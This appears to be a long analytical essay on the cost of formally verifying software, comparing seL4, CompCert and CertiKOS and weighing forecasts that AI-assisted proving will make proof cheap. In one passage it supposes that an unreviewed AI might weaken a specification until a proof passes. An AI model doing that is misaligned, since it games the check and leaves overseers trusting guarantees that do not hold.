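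The US Naval Research Laboratory used a different approach to achieve a lower cost. A separation kernel divides a computer into compartments and controls what passes between them. *Verifying a Separation Kernel for a Cryptographic Device* (Heitmeyer, 2002) described two ways of proving that a device keeps its data separate, one starting from the requirements and the other from the kernel. *Formal specification and verification of data separation in a separation kernel* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2006) described the laboratory's later work on a kernel of about 3,000 lines.

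Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues (2008) saved money by proving less. In *Applying Formal Methods to a Certifiably Secure Software System*, they considered it much too costly to verify all the code, so they built a compact model with only what they needed to reason about security. Unlike the seL4 team, they did not first pay for a full correctness proof, so their result doesn't show that the kernel works correctly in other respects. A price per line for the 3,000 lines would make the two projects look more alike than they are.

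Huang and colleagues' survey lists functional correctness for two older military systems, but their effort per line differed sixteenfold. SHOLIS, a British naval system for helicopter operations, has 27,000 lines and took 19 person-years, or 0.70 per thousand lines. Software for the Eurofighter Typhoon has 35,000 lines and took 1.5 person-years, or 0.04 per thousand. The gap suggests that the two specifications, or the two ways of counting, had little in common, so a funder can infer little about effort from the label "functional correctness" alone.

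### The systems side by side

Dividing effort by size using that survey's figures would produce even stranger results. Huang and colleagues list CompCert at 135,000 lines and 6 person-years, and seL4 at more than 10,000 lines and 31.2 person-years, which would mean seL4 took about 70 times as much labour per line. But CompCert's line count almost certainly includes its proof and seL4's does not, while seL4's labour includes the later security proofs. The survey also lists Microsoft's Hyper-V at 105,000 lines and 1.5 person-years, although its verification project gave up on proving it correct.

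Counts of proof lines also vary. Kleppmann's ratio of 23 for seL4 implies about 200,000 lines of proof. *Designing Systems for Push-Button Verification* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and Wang, 2017) gives 480,000 lines and 11 person-years, which appears to combine the size of a later, larger body of proof with the labour for the original. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) counts more than 600,000 lines, including proofs about software that runs on top of the kernel.

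The "lines of code" column in the table below counts only executable code, as far as the sources allow. The figures for CompCert's 2016 version assume that the compiler and the proof made up the same shares of the total as in 2009. The last row covers Verve, a small operating system included in Huang and colleagues' survey, to show how much effort verifying a weaker property can take.

| System | Year | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines | Property proved |
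|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 2009 | 8,700 | about 200,000 | 22.7 (13.7 without general tools) | 2.6 (1.6) | Functional correctness on one core |
| CompCert | 2009 | 5,900 | 32,000 | 3 | 0.51 | Functional correctness of the translation |
| CompCert | 2016 | about 14,000 | about 76,000 | 6 | about 0.43 | The same, for more of C and more processors |
| mC2 (CertiKOS) | 2016 | 6,500 | – | about 3 | 0.46 | Functional correctness on several cores, and every call returns |
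| Verve | 2010 | 7,550 | – | 0.75 | 0.10 | Safety only |

Labour per line varies by a factor of 26, from 0.10 for Verve to 2.6 for seL4 with its general tools. Without those tools, seL4 falls to 1.6. Verve is the only system in the table without a proof of functional correctness, and leaving it out raises the bottom of the range to 0.43. That fourfold difference is probably an upper limit on the labour saved by proving a weaker property, because Verve's developers also relied on automatic provers. With both exclusions, the range is 0.43 to 1.6, a little under fourfold.

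Reuse explains much of the difference between the two kernels. Counting its general tools, seL4 took nearly six times as much labour per line as mC2, but mC2's figure leaves out CompCert, which had taken 4 person-years by 2011 and 6 by 2016. Adding all of that labour to mC2's figure would raise it to between 1.1 and 1.4 person-years per thousand lines, about half of seL4's. This overstates mC2's labour, since CompCert has many other uses, but a project's labour figure can depend heavily on whether it includes the tools the project reused.

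The same correction doesn't apply to CompCert, because its 3 person-years already included the groundwork. It should be compared with seL4's figure of 2.6, which means the kernel took about five times as much effort per line. Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the two kinds of program and from the freedom to write a compiler in the proof assistant's own language.

seL4 is at the expensive end of the range. A team that already has suitable tools could reasonably budget between 0.4 and 1.6 person-years per thousand lines for a proof of functional correctness, or about $60 to $220 per line at seL4's implied labour rate. The upper end suits C code whose parts are closely connected, and the lower end applies only if the program is built like a compiler or the team can use a framework that someone else has paid for. All the proofs behind this range cover fewer than 15,000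 lines of code, and specialists wrote the software and the proof together.

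## The case that AI-assisted proving will make proof cheap

Most of the cost so far has been specialists' time. If AI can take over most of that work, a range of $60 to $220 per line will be a poor guide to what future proofs cost. Kleppmann made this case in December 2025, and proponents of guaranteed-safe AI, verification researchers and companies that sell verification have made versions of it. They all expect proofs to need less human labour, but that alone doesn't determine how much anyone will spend.

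### Why proof might stop being expensive

Kleppmann argues that verification has stayed rare because, for most systems, the proof would cost more than the bugs it prevents. Writing proofs is slow (seL4 took about half a person-day per line of code), and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to do it. Developers have even less reason to pay for proofs because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

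seL4's accounts give a rough idea of the threshold. The 11.5 person-years spent on its specifications and proofs come to about $184 per line. At that price a proof pays for itself only if bugs would otherwise cost more than $184 per line, which is several times what Ganssle's typical firmware costs to write.

Kleppmann points out that language models are getting good at writing proof scripts, the instructions from which a proof assistant builds a proof. In December 2025 a specialist still had to guide them, but Kleppmann found it easy to imagine full automation "in the next few years". The forecast of cheap proof depends most on this prediction, which he supports by extrapolation, without a measured rate of progress.

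Language models also make things up, which would normally rule them out for work that has to be exactly right. Kleppmann thinks proof is an exception because the proof assistant rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Suppose a model is verifying the sorting program, and its proposed invariant is only that the second list is in order. It can prove that inserting a number keeps the list in order, but not that the final list contains the original numbers, because the invariant doesn't track them. The proof assistant leaves that goal open, and the model can add the missing condition and start again without anyone having to read either attempt.

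Failed proof attempts still use computing time. When a proof fails, the checker's output often doesn't show whether the proof was bad or the goal was false. A bug in the code can make a goal false, and an AI could keep trying to prove it until the AI or a person recognised the fault.

The checker also has to reject any invalid proofs that AI search produces. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. ARIA is more cautious. In its May 2026 call for proposals, it expects AI-driven search to find whatever flaws remain in proof checkers, and invites teams to verify the checkers themselves. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) recommends several independent versions of the checker, each small enough to audit completely.

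Kleppmann's last premise is that AI-written code increases the need for proof, because he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. De Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, cites a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, or less than 20 cents per line. When he wrote in February 2026, nobody was verifying it. At seL4's price, proving the compiler correct would cost hundreds of times as much as writing it did. Unless proof becomes far cheaper, most AI-written code will not be proved correct.

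### Proof as a search problem

Tegmark had made a similar case two years earlier with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that AI might suit this work because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. AI had already learned to search the enormous number of possible games in chess and Go, and they expected it to do the same for proofs.

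Dividing a proof into parts makes the search much smaller. A proof of length 2n, written in an alphabet of two symbols, is one of 2^(2n) possible strings. If the AI can find each half of the proof separately, it has to search only 2^n + 2^n strings. For n = 20, that is about 2 million strings instead of about 1.1 trillion.

The saving depends on knowing where to split the proof, because someone has to state the intermediate result that connects the halves. In a kernel proof, many of these results are invariants, and the seL4 team spent about 6.4 person-years on invariants in the first refinement alone. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that good programmers already have an argument in mind for why their code works, and that large programs consist of smaller functions that an AI can verify separately. Their argument fits CompCert, which is divided into separate passes, better than it fits seL4.

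### Who expects cheap proof, and what they have at stake

Tegmark and Omohundro consider automated proving a requirement. They want to use neural networks to discover useful algorithms, then deploy those algorithms as ordinary code that carries a proof. People would control the specification, with help from AI, and AI would write the code and the proof. They describe the labour behind seL4 as "gargantuan" and conclude that only AI could build such systems quickly enough and in large enough numbers. In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark called this approach "vericoding" and reported rapid gains on test problems.

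ARIA wants tools that let the effort of proof "scale with AI capabilities rather than human labour". Unlike Tegmark, it presents this scaling as a hypothesis, and it has funded work to test it.

De Moura writes that cost has always been the obstacle to proof and that AI "changes the economics". His main evidence is an experiment in which a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompression recovers the original data. He concludes that progress now depends less on the AI than on the platform it works with, a conclusion that favours Lean, which he created. He concedes that zlib is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system.

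Clark Barrett is a Stanford professor and the co-founder of &Truth, a startup that hopes to sell AI verification. He told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* in autumn 2026 that recent successes in mathematics show what is now possible for software. OpenAI had just announced that its AI took less than a week to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. But Metz adds that software is messier than mathematics, and that training AI to verify code is significantly harder.

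The other companies have similar interests. Galois, which sells verification services, promises in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI will make the process "dramatically faster, cheaper, and easier for non-experts to use". But its first planned step is to build benchmarks showing which kinds of proof improve as models get better and which need other help, so it doesn't yet claim to know where the savings will come from. The Indian Express (2026), in *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*, reported that Axiom, a startup with about 20 employees, had raised $200 million at a $1.6 billion valuation. Its rival Harmonic was valued at $1.45 billion. Both began by proving mathematics. One of Axiom's investors spoke only of "early signs" that its technology could help find bugs in AI-written code.

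This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of people might suggest. Tegmark, Omohundro, Barrett and Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, co-wrote the 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. ARIA's call for proposals cites both Kleppmann and de Moura to support its view that AI is changing the cost of proof. Most of these people would also gain funding, customers or influence if others came to share their view.

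### Fewer expert hours, a smaller bill, larger systems

"Verification will become cheap" can mean that each proof needs fewer expert hours, that the total cost falls, or that people can verify much larger systems. Any of these could happen without the others.

AI will reduce expert hours only if it can find invariants as well as fill in routine steps, without a specialist watching. seL4's two refinement proofs took 11 person-years, which suggests there is plenty of time to save. But some of that time went into decisions that a checker can't make, such as when to change a specification to make the proof easier. An AI could propose such changes, but if nobody reviewed them, it might weaken the specification until the proof went through.

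AI-assisted proving will cut the total cost substantially only if proof is a large part of that cost and the AI costs less than the labour it saves. Proof took 11 of the 13.7 person-years spent on seL4, excluding work on its general tools. If AI cut the proof labour to a tenth, the total would fall to 3.8 person-years, a saving of 72 per cent. At seL4's labour rate, that saving is worth about $1.4 million, so an AI bill of that size would cancel it. Even if proofs were free, the total would fall only about fivefold unless AI also did the other work. This calculation leaves out the cost of keeping proofs up to date.

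Using AI may be expensive. ARIA expects its teams to budget up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle. Seven cycles would cost up to £1.4 million, roughly half of a typical team's £2.5–3.5 million budget.

Proofs could also save money on debugging and certification. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that finding and fixing bugs accounts for almost half the cost of a large system over 25 years. De Moura thinks verified code could cut the time needed to certify aircraft, cars and medical devices from years to weeks. Regulators would first have to accept proofs in place of much of the testing they now require.

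Verifying much larger systems takes more than a lower price per line. If labour grows with the square of a program's size, a tenfold fall in the cost of labour lets the same budget cover a program only about three times as large. ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026 lists two separate conditions for success: verification has to get cheaper, and it has to reach a wider range of systems. ARIA also names obstacles that cheaper proof-writing wouldn't remove. Many processors are described only in prose manuals that are hundreds of pages long and ambiguous in places, so someone has to define their behaviour formally before proving anything about it. Today's proof tools were also built for people, and ARIA is paying for new ones that many AI agents could use at once, on proofs perhaps several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

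De Moura expects large systems to become manageable because engineers can verify components separately and then combine them. This works if each component's specification covers everything the others rely on.

### Why spending may rise as the price falls

Suppose a company pays $200 per line to verify 10,000 lines of code, for a total of $2 million. If the price falls to $20 per line and the company verifies 100,000 lines, it still spends $2 million. If it verifies a million lines at that price, it spends $20 million. Spending rises whenever the amount of verified code grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

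Kleppmann's comparison between the cost of proof and the cost of bugs shows why the amount of proof could grow so much. At $184 per line, proof makes sense for a few critical programs, but at $20 it would cost no more than typical firmware costs to write, and far more developers could justify it. De Moura expects demand from almost any serious project in which bugs are expensive. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022. If proof prevented 1 per cent of those losses, it would save $15.6 billion a year, about 5,000 times what seL4 and its proof cost. Neither Kleppmann nor de Moura estimates how quickly buyers would respond to a lower price, so whether total spending would rise or fall remains a guess.

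Attackers' use of AI could raise demand for proof even if proof stayed expensive. According to Galois, Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models, so leaving bugs in place has become more dangerous. But a developer who can find and remove most bugs cheaply has less to gain from a guarantee. Galois replies that defenders have to find every bug, because an attacker needs only one. That argument is strongest for software where a single break-in would be disastrous.

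ARIA's spending shows how savings from better AI can fund more ambitious work. General-purpose AI improved faster than the agency had expected, so it dropped its plan to train specialised models and moved the £18 million set aside for them into more ambitious verification tools. Its cybersecurity teams choose a new target after each eight-week cycle, so better AI leads to harder targets. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asks whether these methods are ready for a "Y2K-scale effort", a reference to the worldwide repair of software before the year 2000.

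Tegmark and Omohundro consider provable safety worth "possibly large amounts of expense" and never promise that it will be cheap. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, and put the world's annual economic output at the time at $105 trillion. A funder can therefore accept everything they say about automated proving and still need a larger budget. Cheaper proofs justify a smaller budget only if the list of things to verify stays the same.

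### Forecasts and their deadlines

| Date | Source | Forecast or hypothesis | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tegmark and Omohundro | AI may soon routinely prove properties of programs vastly faster and better than was then possible | None |
| November 2025 | *Provably Safe AI* | AI will soon be much better at writing code together with its proof | None |
| December 2025 | Kleppmann | Proof-writing becomes fully automated | "The next few years" |
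| February 2026 | De Moura | Developers rebuild critical software, layer by layer, with proofs | None |
| May 2026 | ARIA | AI can make high-assurance cyber defence practical at scale | Projects end in November 2027 |
| Autumn 2026 | Metz, on &Truth and its rivals | AI could verify in hours or days what takes experts years | None |

None of the deadlines for these predictions had passed by October 2026. Tegmark and Omohundro had written "soon" three years earlier, but they gave no date or measure of success, so nobody can say whether they were right.

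In 2014 and 2016, the seL4 team hoped that verified software would soon cost no more than ordinary software, which proved too optimistic. The team was counting on earlier kinds of automation, so its mistake doesn't refute forecasts based on language models, but it does show how easily experts can underestimate the work that remains. ARIA, by contrast, underestimated how fast AI would progress, and *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes ARIA's change of plan to that faster progress.

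ARIA's projects are the closest thing to a test with a deadline. The agency's programme page lists eight, which share £22 million. ARIA envisaged teams of two to four people working for at most 15 months, or at most 5 person-years per team. At the 0.4 to 1.6 person-years per thousand lines that past projects suggest, that would be enough to prove about 3,000 to 12,500 lines functionally correct. A team that went well beyond 12,500 lines would have good evidence that AI had reduced the labour. The comparison would be fair only if the team proved something as demanding as functional correctness, but ARIA requires proofs only of a component's key security properties.

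## The case that specification and upkeep will dominate the bill

Even if AI makes proof almost free, somebody still has to decide what to prove, check that the formal statement means what its author intended, and keep the proof current as the software changes. Some researchers expect this work to make up most of the cost of verification. Kleppmann, who forecasts cheap proof, expects the challenge to move to defining the specification correctly. He also thinks writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, so on his view the move would still save a lot of labour.

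Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* is more pessimistic. It distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Verifying the GCC compiler would be extremely expensive, but CompCert's developers have shown how to do it. Verifying a web browser is difficult because nobody can state precisely what a web browser should do. If proofs became abundant, the article predicts, engineers would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because even an AI like Claude can't tell people what they should want their software to do.

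Dickson (2024) makes a similar argument about AI safety in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepts that AI will probably help prove theorems, but he thinks many of the greatest challenges come earlier, in modelling and specification, where he sees much less evidence that AI will help soon.

Software can fail to meet its specification, or meet a specification that is wrong. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls these the "spec-implementation gap" and the "world-spec gap". Cheaper proof directly reduces only the cost of closing the spec-implementation gap.

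### How much free proof would save

seL4's accounts put a ceiling on the savings. Of the 22.7 person-years, 11 went into proofs about seL4 itself, 9 into general tools, 2.2 into the kernel and 0.5 into the two specifications. If the 11 person-years of proof became k times cheaper, the total would be 11.7 + 11/k. A tenfold fall leaves 12.8 person-years, and free proof leaves 11.7, a saving of about half. Once proof is ten times cheaper, further progress in proving can save only another 1.1 person-years.

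| What becomes free | Person-years left | Saving | Total falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, except finding and proving invariants | 18.1 | 20% | 1.3 |
| All seL4-specific proof | 11.7 | 48% | 1.9 |
| General tools, and proof except invariants | 9.1 | 60% | 2.5 |
| General tools and all proof | 2.7 | 88% | 8.4 |
| General tools, all proof and the kernel code | 0.5 | 98% | 45 |

The rows that treat tools as free are closer to what a second kernel would cost, since it could reuse many of them.

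These figures support the third view less than its holders might expect. If tools and proof are free, writing the kernel takes most of the remaining labour and specification only 19 per cent. Specification dominates only if AI writes the kernel as well, and the whole bill is then only half a person-year, or about $70,000 at seL4's labour rate.

Half a person-year understates the labour that specification took. During the first refinement proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification, and that work was counted as proof effort. If an AI had proposed those changes and a person had spent a day reviewing each one (an illustrative figure), the review would have taken about 1.4 person-years, nearly three times the labour of writing the two specifications.

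### Whether invariants count as proof

The ceiling also depends on how invariants are classified. They took 80 per cent of the effort in the first refinement, or about 6.4 person-years. Klein and colleagues report that a UCLA team trying to verify an operating system in the 1970s also found that reasoning about invariants dominated the effort.

An invariant is logically part of the proof. Someone who relies on the verified sorting function needs to know that its output is an ordered rearrangement of its input, but not what condition relates the two lists while the function runs. An AI can therefore guess at invariants as often as the computing budget allows, which it can't safely do with a specification.

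Finding the right guess can still take a lot of work. Tan, Donaldson and colleagues verified a cache coherence protocol, the rules that keep different processors' copies of the same data consistent. After dozens of iterations, their invariant had nearly 800 conditions, which produced over 54,000 proof goals. That is about 68 per condition, so adding one condition to repair a failed proof can create dozens of new goals, some of which may fail in turn. They built a tool to generate the repetitive parts of these proofs, and an AI could plausibly take over more of them, but choosing the missing condition requires understanding why the design works.

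The evidence that AI can prove seL4's theorems doesn't show whether it can find invariants. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, but people had already written the theorem statements. A funder who doubts that AI can find invariants should use the table rows that exclude invariant-finding, where the saving is at most 60 per cent.

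### Why kernels are cheap to specify

seL4's low spending on specification may also reflect the kind of program it is. Galois lists what the most useful specifications have in common: the mathematics is fairly simple, the specification is easy to reason about, there is a clear boundary between the system and everything else, designers and users agree on what should happen there, and the specification changes little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description. They are also the main successes of formal verification, so cost records from finished projects come mostly from software that is easy to specify.

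Galois' clients often have nothing like this. Asked for a specification of a giant system, a client may produce two slides or 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. When the engineers find that the system contradicts the document, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that someone changed that part six months ago. These are anecdotes, but they come from a firm that *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) describes as a 110-person contract research company that has written proofs for parsers, cryptography, protocols and physical control systems.

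Galois's work on PDF shows how specification can use up a budget before proof begins. PDF was hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard and many working implementations. Users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection of files, most were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification in a DARPA project called SafeDocs, but the result matched neither what existing readers do nor what the engineers thought readers should do, a problem that free proof would not have solved.

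A complete specification isn't always necessary, though. The Rust compiler checks that programs written in the safe part of the language cause no memory errors, and this requirement is the same for every program. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, such errors account for 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities. A PDF reader could therefore have a valuable guarantee even though nobody can define a PDF. The third view is much stronger for guarantees about everything a system does than for narrow properties that many programs share.

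Even a narrow guarantee needs a formal definition of the programming language, which costs money to write. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* reports that C has dozens of incompatible formal definitions, so proofs based on one often can't be combined with proofs based on another. A shared definition would spread the cost over many projects, and the article predicts that AI will speed up writing one.

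Then someone has to check the specification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real software libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud division. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a Stanford researcher's post, concludes that machine-checked proof can leave people with only the task of "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant".

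### Specifying safety in the outside world

Unlike a kernel's specification, which describes what happens at the kernel's boundary, a safety specification for an AI system that acts in the world has to describe what happens beyond the system's boundary, in places its developers neither built nor control.

Dickson's example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. NASA engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard program would not make it fail. The proof didn't cover the landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof of the software would not reduce the other 80 per cent.

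He expects screening DNA orders to be far harder. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus inside a human body over several years to predict precisely whether it would harm people. In 2022 a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need measurements of a real body to start from, and gathering such data is often the most expensive part of modelling. For chatbots, even the definition of harm is unclear. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a specification that only required true statements would not rule out misinformation.

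Dickson estimates that experts have already spent millions of hours on the science that such models would need. One million hours is about 550 person-years, over a thousand times what seL4's specifications took. That work served many purposes, so it can't all be counted toward one safety specification. But experts haven't yet built the models that Dickson thinks a proof would require, so nobody knows what finishing them would cost.

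One reply published with the essay accepts Dickson's criticism of some of Tegmark and Omohundro's bolder claims, but objects that he replaces a narrow proposal with an impossible one. A machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens needs no model of the human body. Its specification could resemble a kernel's, because it concerns only which sequences the machine accepts. But this narrow version is cheaper because it guarantees less. A list of known pathogens doesn't cover new ones, while the screening system that Dalrymple and colleagues describe has to relate molecular structure to disease.

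Defenders of provable safety also deny that a proof about the physical world has to simulate it. Suppose a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k is at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v. Its energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). We can prove this bound without calculating the weight's path. Engineers could design machines to obey similar bounds. Dickson's critics are right that full simulation isn't always necessary, but he could answer that nobody has found such a simple conserved quantity for a human body or a large neural network.

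The difficulty arises even when an AI interacts only with other software. Suppose an agent must never trigger an unknown fault in a database server on the internet. Each message it sends might be harmless on its own, but a particular sequence of them might trigger the fault. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe how the servers behave, including faults their developers haven't found. A rule against contacting any server is easy to specify but would prevent most useful work. Much of the cost comes from finding a rule between those extremes.

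### AI drafts for people to review

Proponents answer that AI can write specifications too, so people will only have to review them. Galois itself advertises "generating specifications" as one of the tasks that AI can automate. This doesn't quite contradict its pessimistic article, since an AI may be able to write down what a client wants without being able to decide it for them.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes how such a division of labour can work. The person writes the objective in ordinary prose. AI agents then look for inconsistencies and omissions, and interview the person to settle them. The answers go into a full set of requirements, still in prose, before anyone writes a formal specification or any code. Agents then write the program, specification, proof and tests, including tests meant to show that the proof rules something out.

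The agents also produce a "certificate", which restates the specification in simpler terms, with a proof that the specification implies the restatement. The certificate can therefore claim less than the agents proved, but never more. For the sorting function, a certificate might state that the output is always in order. That is true and easy to review, but a reviewer who read only the certificate would not learn whether the function keeps the original numbers.

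Hickey directed a small group of agents this way for five weeks, covering software and a modest computer chip, and no person reviewed any of the proofs. In one two-week period, the checker and the agents' cross-checks caught about 250 design errors, including claims with the wrong scope and faulty formal statements. So some of the work of checking statements can also be automated. But Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that others would get the same results. He also knew what he wanted well enough to answer the agents' questions, which many of Galois' clients could not do.

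Cheap proof may make specification cheaper too. A reader commenting on Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, agrees that the bottleneck moves to writing the right statement, but adds that cheaper proofs make it easier to try out different statements. A team that waits months for a proof has little room for mistakes in its specification. If each attempt takes an hour, the team can prove several consequences of a draft, notice one that it doesn't want, and correct the draft the same day. The ceiling calculated from seL4's accounts leaves out this effect because it holds the cost of specification fixed.

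### What changes cost the seL4 team

The third view also concerns upkeep. Klein and colleagues could not give a general cost for re-verification, but they recorded several cases.

| Change to seL4 | Labour to design and write it | Labour to re-verify |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call combining existing ones | 1 day | under 0.25 person-months |
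| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | not reported | about 1 person-year |

The new system call carried out a short sequence of existing calls as one step, so it required few changes to the old proofs. Interrupts and page tables, which control how programs access memory, affected much more. The team changed about 12 per cent of the existing Haskell code and added another 37 per cent. The old invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new features required many new ones, and the team had to prove that every kernel operation preserved them. Re-verification added about 32 per cent to the time already spent on verification.

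A small change to a verified system can require a lot of proof work, as it did when the seL4 team added reply capabilities. In seL4, a capability is a token that gives a program permission to do something. A reply capability lets a program answer one message. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Creating and deleting capabilities safely depends on many conditions. The kernel had previously done both only under tight control, so the team now had to prove those conditions for many new paths through the code. Some turned out to be false, which forced the team to write special-case proofs or to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

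This change affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but re-verifying it took about one person-year, or about 17 per cent of the original proof effort. The original effort here must mean about 6 person-years, probably because much of the proof didn't yet exist. One person-year is 9 per cent of the final 11 person-years. If the change affected at most 435 of the finished kernel's 8,700 lines, re-verifying it cost at least $320 per line, compared with about $176 per line for the original proofs.

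Eleven changes of this kind would take as much labour as all of seL4's original proofs. A kernel that needs one every five years would reach that total in 55 years, while a product that needs one every month would reach it in less than a year. The cost of upkeep therefore depends on how often the design changes, which a price per line leaves out. Verification also saves some maintenance, because the team no longer has to fix bugs in the verified code.

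Some of the cost of verification is in changes that developers forgo. The team's best unverified version of the message-passing shortcut took 188 processor cycles, while the verified one took 227, about 21 per cent longer. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but re-verification may not be worth the effort for small gains.

Each additional property proved about a system also adds to later upkeep. In July 2025, seL4's developers added a capability for sending a certain kind of interrupt. The proof repository shows related updates in at least five directories, including those for access control and information flow. The security proofs took little effort to add, but they now have to be updated when the kernel gains a new kind of permission.

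### Proof repair by AI

Most of this upkeep is proof, so AI that makes proof cheap should make upkeep cheaper too. Ochem (2026) gives an example in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*. Seven years earlier, he had proved some memory operations correct in SPARK, a programming language with built-in specifications. The code hadn't changed, but the latest version of the automatic prover could no longer complete the proof. He expected the repair to take several days, but an AI agent given a few high-level hints finished it in about an hour. The agent then revised the proof so that the prover needed less time.

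The several days are Ochem's estimate, since he never did the repair by hand, and he is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. The task was also about as easy as upkeep gets, because the code was known to be correct, its specification was finished, and it already contained notes explaining why each step worked. The seL4 team had none of these advantages when it added reply capabilities, because some of the conditions it was trying to prove were false.

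Researchers have only begun to measure the harder cases. Li (2025) writes in *Agent-Based Automated Proof Engineering in Real Formal Libraries* that existing benchmarks largely ignore maintenance, and proposes one built from real changes to proof libraries. *VerusWeave* (2026) tests agents on repairing proofs about concurrent programs, but keeps the code and the specification fixed. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), an agent fixes faults in verified compilers and updates the correctness proofs to match, even when the repair changes the formal definition of how programs behave.

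An agent with that much freedom creates more work for reviewers. If it changes the definition of a language, a theorem about the compiler may keep the same wording and mean something different. *Event-B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that can change a formal model as well as its proof. The agent reruns every proof after each change to the model, which shows whether the theorems still hold, but not whether the model still describes the system people wanted. Hickey's method does not let the agents that write proofs change the statements they are proving.

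Under such a rule, people would need to review only the changes to specifications, and AI could repair the rest. That would help most with changes like reply capabilities, where a small amount of new code broke invariants throughout the kernel. It would save much less on a product whose requirements change every month, because someone would still have to decide on each new requirement.

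## Whether effort grows in proportion to size

A price per line is only useful if twice as much code takes twice as much labour. While still verifying the kernel, members of the seL4 team guessed that their effort grew with the square of its size (Matichuk 2018, *Automation for Proof Engineering*). The prices per line all come from systems with fewer than 15,000 lines of code, so the difference between proportional and quadratic growth matters most when pricing a larger system.

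Let E be the labour spent on proof and L the number of lines of code. The two cost models are:

- linear: E = c × L
- quadratic: E = q × L²

The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. With L in thousands of lines, c is about 1.26 if effort is cL, and q is about 0.145 if effort is qL².

| Lines of code | Linear model (person-years) | Quadratic model (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
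| 870 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 8,700 (seL4) | 11 | 11 |
| 26,100 | 33 | 99 |
| 87,000 | 110 | 1,100 |

A system ten times seL4's size needs 10 times the proof effort under the linear model and 100 times under the quadratic one. At seL4's labour rate of $139,000 per person-year, the proof would cost about $15 million in the first case and $153 million in the second. Under the quadratic model, the cost per line also grows with the system, here from $176 to about $1,760.

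### What the seL4 team measured

The seL4 group published three studies of its own records, each relating a different pair of quantities.

Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013), in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, compared the length of specifications with the length of code. For each call that programs can make to the kernel, they counted the lines that the call uses in the C code and in each of the two specifications. The correlation with the C code was 0.95 for the executable specification and 0.92 for the abstract one, where 1 is a perfect match. They also counted function points, a standard measure of how much a program does for its users, from the kernel's manual. The correlation between function points and code length was only 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance.

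So once a team has a formal specification, it can probably use it to forecast the amount of code. But the study covered only one kernel, and Wilson (2013), who reviewed it, hoped to see it repeated on other systems. Different calls also share code, so the same lines can count towards several data points, which may make the match look better than it is.

In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) plotted the person-weeks spent on six proofs and three specifications from the seL4 work against the final length of each. A straight line accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation in effort. They also compared the effort that engineers reported for 24 individual contributions with the number of lines they had changed, and a straight line accounted for 93 per cent of the variation. The slopes were quite different, probably partly because the second comparison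 includes text that was later rewritten.

The number of lines of proof written per person-year seems at least roughly stable across other projects, varying about threefold among three teams. seL4's engineers wrote about 15,000 lines per person-year. CompCert's developers wrote about 11,000 while also writing the compiler, and CertiKOS's developers wrote about 32,000 if the project took 3 person-years in total.

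### Fifteen thousand lemmas

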